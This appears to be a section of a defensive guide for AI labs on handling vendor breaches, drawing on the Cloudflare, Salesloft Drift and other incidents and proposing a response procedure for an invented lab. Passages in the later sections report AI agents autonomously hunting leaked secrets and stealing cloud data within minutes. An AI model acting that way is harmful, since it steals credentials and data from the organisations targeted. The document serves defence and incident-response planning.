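Cloudflare's staff had left these credentials unchanged because they mistakenly believed nobody used them. If they had been right, Cloudflare could have deleted the credentials without breaking anything. A lab should therefore delete any exposed credential with no known user and see whether anything stops working.

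An attacker began trying the credentials on 14 November, 27 days after Cloudflare detected the original attack. The attacker could not log in to Cloudflare's Okta or its customer dashboard. The attacker did get into the Amazon account, but its environment had no connection to Cloudflare's global network or customer data. The next day the attacker used the Moveworks token and the Smartsheet account to enter the wiki and the bug database.

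The attacker searched Cloudflare's wiki for words such as "secret" and "token" and opened 202 of its 194,100 pages. They also opened 36 of about two million tickets in the bug database, including some about replacing secrets, bypassing second factors and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. A lab should run its response from a separate chat and document store, because an intruder may be reading the usual ones.

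On 16 November the attacker created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, to use if Cloudflare disabled the Smartsheet account. On 22 November they installed Sliver, a remote-control tool, on the Atlassian server. Over the next day they viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories and copied 76 of them to that server. Cloudflare couldn't tell whether the copies had left its network, so it treated them as stolen.

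An automated alert exposed the attacker on 23 November, Thanksgiving Day, when they added the Smartsheet account to a group of administrators.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:58 | The attacker changes the administrators' group |
| 16:00 | The security team receives an alert |
| 16:12 | Analysts begin to investigate |
| 16:35 | Analysts disable the Smartsheet account |
| 17:23 | Analysts find and disable the false employee account |
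| 10:44 the next day | The attacker's last known activity |
| 11:59 the next day | Cloudflare removes Sliver |

Disabling the first account took 35 minutes, but the attacker remained active for another 18 hours, probably because Sliver did not depend on either account. Responders have to look for anything an intruder added as well as anything stolen.

Segmentation limited the damage by dividing the network so that access to one part didn't open the others. The attacker tried to reach the build system, the alerting system, the release system and a console server in an unfinished data centre in São Paulo. Prince and colleagues credit access controls, firewall rules and hardware keys with blocking these attempts. They report no evidence that the attacker reached the global network, customer databases or AI models.

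An AI lab with similar barriers would probably have kept its weights but could have lost valuable research.

Cloudflare believed that a state was responsible and that the attacker wanted lasting access to its global network. It replaced all of its more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems for traces of the attacker, and reinstalled the software on every machine in the global network. It also sent the São Paulo equipment back to the manufacturers. They found nothing, but Cloudflare replaced the hardware anyway. The work occupied much of the technical staff from 27 November to 5 January. CrowdStrike investigated separately and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

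### The Salesloft Drift theft of August 2025

Drift is an AI chat tool that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, connected it to services such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support cases. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the access tokens for these connections.

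The thieves used the tokens to copy data from at least 8 August to 18 August. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. CRN's *Cloudflare Says Customer Support Data Impacted In Salesloft Drift Breach* names Google and the security companies Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks among the victims.

The attacker entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days measuring how much data it held and how fast they could request it. On 17 August they copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the job. Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed the theft from other logs.

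Salesloft disconnected Drift from Salesforce for all customers on 20 August and asked them to reconnect it. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) notes that Salesloft's notice didn't mention the token theft. Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was affected, followed the vendors' instructions, and began a wider response two days later. Google then found that the attackers had also targeted Drift's connections to other services. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports Google's advice to treat every Drift token as compromised. A customer who had replaced only the Salesforce token could still have been exposed.

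Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put secrets in support cases, but some paste in keys or logs. Cloudflare's staff wrote programs to search the stolen text for strings that looked like Cloudflare secrets, and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. The company replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

Cloudflare's customers had put those tokens in the tickets, so an inventory of the secrets that Cloudflare had given to Salesloft would not have included any of them. An AI lab has the same problem with its own customers' API keys, and its engineers may paste passwords into tickets at the lab's vendors. The inventory of secrets should therefore include every support system that the lab or its vendors run. The lab should also search attachments, because although the Drift thieves took only text, the intruder at Okta found session tokens in attached files.

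### The procedure

The table sets out a procedure for Tern, the invented lab. The incident lead runs the response, and Tern always has one on call.

| Step | Who may order it | Evidence that ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open an incident | Any security analyst on duty | A list of what the vendor can do at Tern, and the earliest date an intruder might have had that power |
| 2. Cut or narrow the vendor's access | The analyst on duty, or the incident lead if staff would be locked out | A test using the vendor's own credential fails |
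| 3. End sessions | The incident lead | Sessions that were already open stop working in every application |
| 4. Replace secrets | The incident lead, through the owner of each system | Tern's systems reject every old secret |
| 5. Search Tern's logs | The head of investigations | An explanation for all activity since the earliest date, or a decision to treat the data as stolen |
| 6. Restore access in stages | The security chief and the system's owner together | Each stage runs for an agreed period without unexplained activity |
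| 7. Close the incident | The security chief, after a review by someone outside the response | The reviewer tries a sample of old secrets and all of them fail |

Several steps will overlap. Tern should copy its logs before it changes anything, for example, and start searching them straight away.

**Deciding early.** Tern shouldn't wait for the vendor to confirm a breach. Okta initially suspected that the trouble lay with 1Password, and Salesloft's first notice reported a security issue in Drift but left out the theft of the tokens. Tern can instead compare the expected loss with the cost of acting. If *p* is the chance that an intruder controls the vendor's access, *L* is the loss that cutting it would prevent and *C* is the cost of cutting it, Tern should act when

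*p* × *L* > *C*

To use invented figures, if a day without its analytics vendor costs Tern $2,000 and a breach could cost $1 million, Tern should disconnect the vendor once the chance of a breach exceeds 0.2%, so a credible rumour is enough. If a day without the identity provider costs $5 million and a breach could cost $200 million, the threshold is 2.5%. A tested emergency login that reduced the cost of the outage to $500,000 would lower that threshold to 0.25%. Nobody can estimate the chance of a breach precisely during an incident, but Tern can work out the thresholds beforehand and give them to the analysts on duty.

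**Narrowing access.** Which access to cut depends on what the vendor can control. Tern can block an endpoint vendor's updates and remote commands while the agent keeps recording activity. It can stop accepting new releases from a software publisher and leave the installed version running. If the identity provider may be compromised, Tern can first close the provider's administration console and the most sensitive applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* lists further measures from the security company Sygnia, such as allowing cloud administration only from trusted locations and limiting servers' outgoing connections to approved destinations.

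**Replacing secrets.** Tern should cut the vendor's access first, or the intruder may collect the new secrets too. It should then remove accounts and credentials that the intruder added, replace the secrets that can create or reveal others, such as administrators' keys, and finally replace ordinary passwords. Microsoft and the security company GitGuardian advise replacing a publicly exposed secret without waiting for proof of misuse, according to Help Net Security.

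Even Microsoft may have failed to replace every secret stolen from it. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports researchers' findings that attackers used secrets stolen from Microsoft to publish malicious packages in May 2026. Microsoft apparently never replaced those secrets, and the same attackers seem to have used them again to compromise 73 of its repositories.

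**Searching logs.** Tern has to search its logs from the earliest date in step 1, which may be months before the vendor's notice. The attackers who stole the Drift tokens got into Salesloft's platform in or after March and used the tokens in August. Tern should look for new accounts, new credentials on existing applications, changes to administrators' groups and unusually large downloads. If the logs don't show whether someone copied a file, Tern should treat the file as stolen, as Cloudflare did.

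**Restoring access.** After the Drift theft, Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce account. It reconnected them one by one, each with new secrets and stricter controls, and began replacing those secrets weekly. ConnectWise also restored its services in phases, according to Tom's Hardware. Tern could reconnect a vendor to a test account first, then to one department and finally to everyone, with administrators last. It should ask the vendor how the intruder got in and what has changed since. If the vendor never finds out how the intruder got in, as Microsoft never did with its stolen key, Tern should keep the vendor's permissions permanently narrower or replace the vendor.

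### How long customers waited for notice

The next table compares vendor breaches for which both dates are public. In some cases the earliest known date is the day the vendor noticed the intruder, so customers waited longer than the table shows.

| Breach | Earliest known date | Notice | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | 10 July: rogue Google certificate | Late August, after a user in Iran raised the alarm | About 7 weeks |
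| SolarWinds, 2020 | March: first version with the backdoor | December | About 9 months |
| Microsoft (Storm-0558), 2023 | May: first thefts of email | 23 June, to the Commerce Department | At least 3 weeks |
| Okta support system, 2023 | 28 September | 19 October, to all customers | 21 days |
| BeyondTrust, 2024 | 2 December: vendor notices unusual activity | 8 December, to the US Treasury | At least 6 days |
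| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | 12 August: entry at Cloudflare | 23 August, to Cloudflare | 11 days |
| Mixpanel, 2025 | 9 November: vendor learns of the intrusion | 25 November: OpenAI receives the affected data | At least 16 days for the data |
| Fireworks AI, first warning, 2026 | 6 October: vendor finds the intruder | 7 to 9 October | At least 1 to 3 days |
| Fireworks AI, second warning, 2026 | 24 October: entry to development machines | 2 November, to partners | 9 days, if both dates concern the same intrusion |
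| WorkOS, 2026 | 25 October | 2 November | 8 days |

The waits in 2026 are shorter than most of the earlier ones, but ten well-known cases can't show that vendors in general have become faster. Customers can sometimes warn each other before the vendor does. According to Bradbury's dates, 1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta 20 days before Okta alerted all its customers. If 1Password had also told other Okta customers that day, they could have started checking their own administrators' sessions.

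### How quickly intruders use stolen credentials

In the fastest case reported in 2026, an AI agent went from searching for leaked secrets to stealing data in five minutes. It found an application's secret on GitHub and used it to copy data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for keys and passwords. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) adds that when a batch of the agent's requests failed because they were in the wrong format, the agent corrected them in about 28 seconds without human help.

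Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) cautions that the five-minute figure comes from a single case and is not an average. Help Net Security describes the case as part of a campaign built on the ARTEX tool, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it only to AI agents in general.

Other cases took longer but still left defenders little time. Help Net Security reports that Google's researchers saw attackers go from a compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. According to *SecBlog Weekly 012* (Reed, 2026), the FBI warned on 13 November that some intrusions using ARTEX had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Sygnia investigated a lone attacker who started with one Amazon cloud key and, with AI assistance, did in 72 hours what would otherwise have taken weeks.

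The security company Barracuda suffered a similar attack the same month. *Hackers accessed Barracuda's cloud* (Cimpanu, 2026) traces it to a cloud key that Barracuda had issued to an outside AI provider. Barracuda did not revoke the key when the project ended, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Hacken zonder vakkennis*, and hackers breached the provider in October. An intruder used the key on 1 November and within a day had moved from Barracuda's cloud accounts to its source code and the servers that run its services.

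The intrusion at Barracuda lasted 44 hours, according to the company's own account, *Forty-four hours* (Kjoelen, 2026). An employee noticed it on 4 November, after it had ended. The logs were too sparse to show what the intruder had seen, so Barracuda assumed the intruder had seen every key within reach and replaced them all.

Deleting a secret from code doesn't hide it from these tools. GitGuardian gave an ARTEX agent a practice repository containing nine secrets. The agent found eight in every run in which it investigated, including an Amazon key that the developer had removed in the next change after adding it. The AI model behind the agent declined to use the secrets, so the test measured only how well the agent could search. GitGuardian has an interest in the result because it sells tools for finding leaked secrets, but Microsoft's case shows that attackers do use the secrets they find.

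### Whether notice measured in days still helps

A vendor's notice that arrives after a few days is too late to prevent the first theft of documents and passwords. Even one day is 288 times as long as the five minutes in Microsoft's case.

The weights are different if the lab limits how fast data can leave. The smallest useful part of Tern's model, 125 gigabytes, would take 28 hours to leave at 10 megabits per second. A warning within a day might arrive in time, but one after eight days would not. To keep that part from leaving during a wait of 21 days, as in the Okta case, Tern would need a limit of about 550 kilobits per second:

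(125 × 10⁹ × 8 bits) ÷ (21 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 551,000 bits per second

Notice also helps to prevent a second attack, even when it comes late. Cloudflare had almost four weeks to replace the credentials that the attacker eventually used against it. GitGuardian found that about 64% of the valid secrets it had discovered in 2022 still worked four years later, so attackers can often wait before using stolen credentials.

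A lab should therefore keep the notice terms in its contracts but rely on automatic controls for the first few hours, such as blocking any vendor key that reads far more data than usual. A person would then decide whether to turn the key back on. False alarms would sometimes interrupt useful work. Tern shouldn't apply the same rule to its identity provider, because an attacker could trigger it to lock out staff. Decoy credentials are another option, and Microsoft says decoys have reduced the attack traffic that reaches real systems.

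ARTEX attacks are currently noisy, which makes them easier to detect. In autumn 2026, Google's researchers expected fully autonomous agents to carry out stealthier attacks within three to six months, so a lab shouldn't expect attacks to stay this easy to detect for long.

### A yearly exercise

Tern can test the procedure once a year by disabling its identity provider for a working day and replacing all its signing keys. Staff know the week of the exercise but not the day. In the morning, the organisers block the provider and end everyone's sessions. Administrators should be able to restore essential services through the emergency accounts. Training jobs already running should continue normally, and the separate login for the weights should still work.

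The security team then replaces the keys that sign internal login tokens, certificates and software images, and asks the identity provider to replace the key for Tern's account. Tern can practise replacing keys for consumer applications on a test application, because replacing the real ones would disrupt users. OpenAI had to give its users weeks to update before it revoked old certificates.

Before the exercise, an organiser hides a test password in a support ticket at a vendor and leaves a working service account labelled "unused". Responders pass only if they find both. Tern might record results like these:

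| Record | Invented result | What Tern changes |
|---|---|---|
| Time from warning to disconnection | 2 hours 10 minutes | Lets the analyst on duty act without an executive |
| Old sessions that still work an hour later | Three applications | Adds a separate logout for each |
| Signing keys replaced during the day | 41 of 44, in nine hours | Finds an owner for the other three |
| Unexpected failures | Door locks and the nightly backup | Gives both a way to work without the provider |
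| Hidden credentials found | One of two | Adds vendors' support tickets to the search |

Cloudflare's 35 minutes from alert to the first disabled account, on a public holiday, is a reasonable target for the first record.

If 1,000 employees each lose two hours, the exercise takes up about a year of one person's work. It could also cause a real outage, so Tern should start with one department for two hours and stop if customers lose service or the security team loses its alerts. A discussion around a table takes much less staff time and can reveal that nobody knows who may disconnect a vendor, but it is less likely to reveal that the door locks depend on single sign-on.

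### Signs that a lab is not ready

- Nobody on duty at night can disconnect a vendor without an executive's approval.
- The security team needs more than an hour to list the keys that a vendor holds.
- Staff leave exposed credentials in place because they believe nobody uses them.
- The inventory of secrets leaves out support tickets, wikis and old versions of code.
- Only one engineer knows how to replace a signing key, or the lab avoids doing it for fear of an outage.
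- The lab deletes its logs after 30 days.
- The response team's only chat service relies on the identity provider that it may have to disconnect.
- The lab reconnects vendors after a breach with the same permissions as before.
- The last exercise broke nothing, which probably means that it tested too little.
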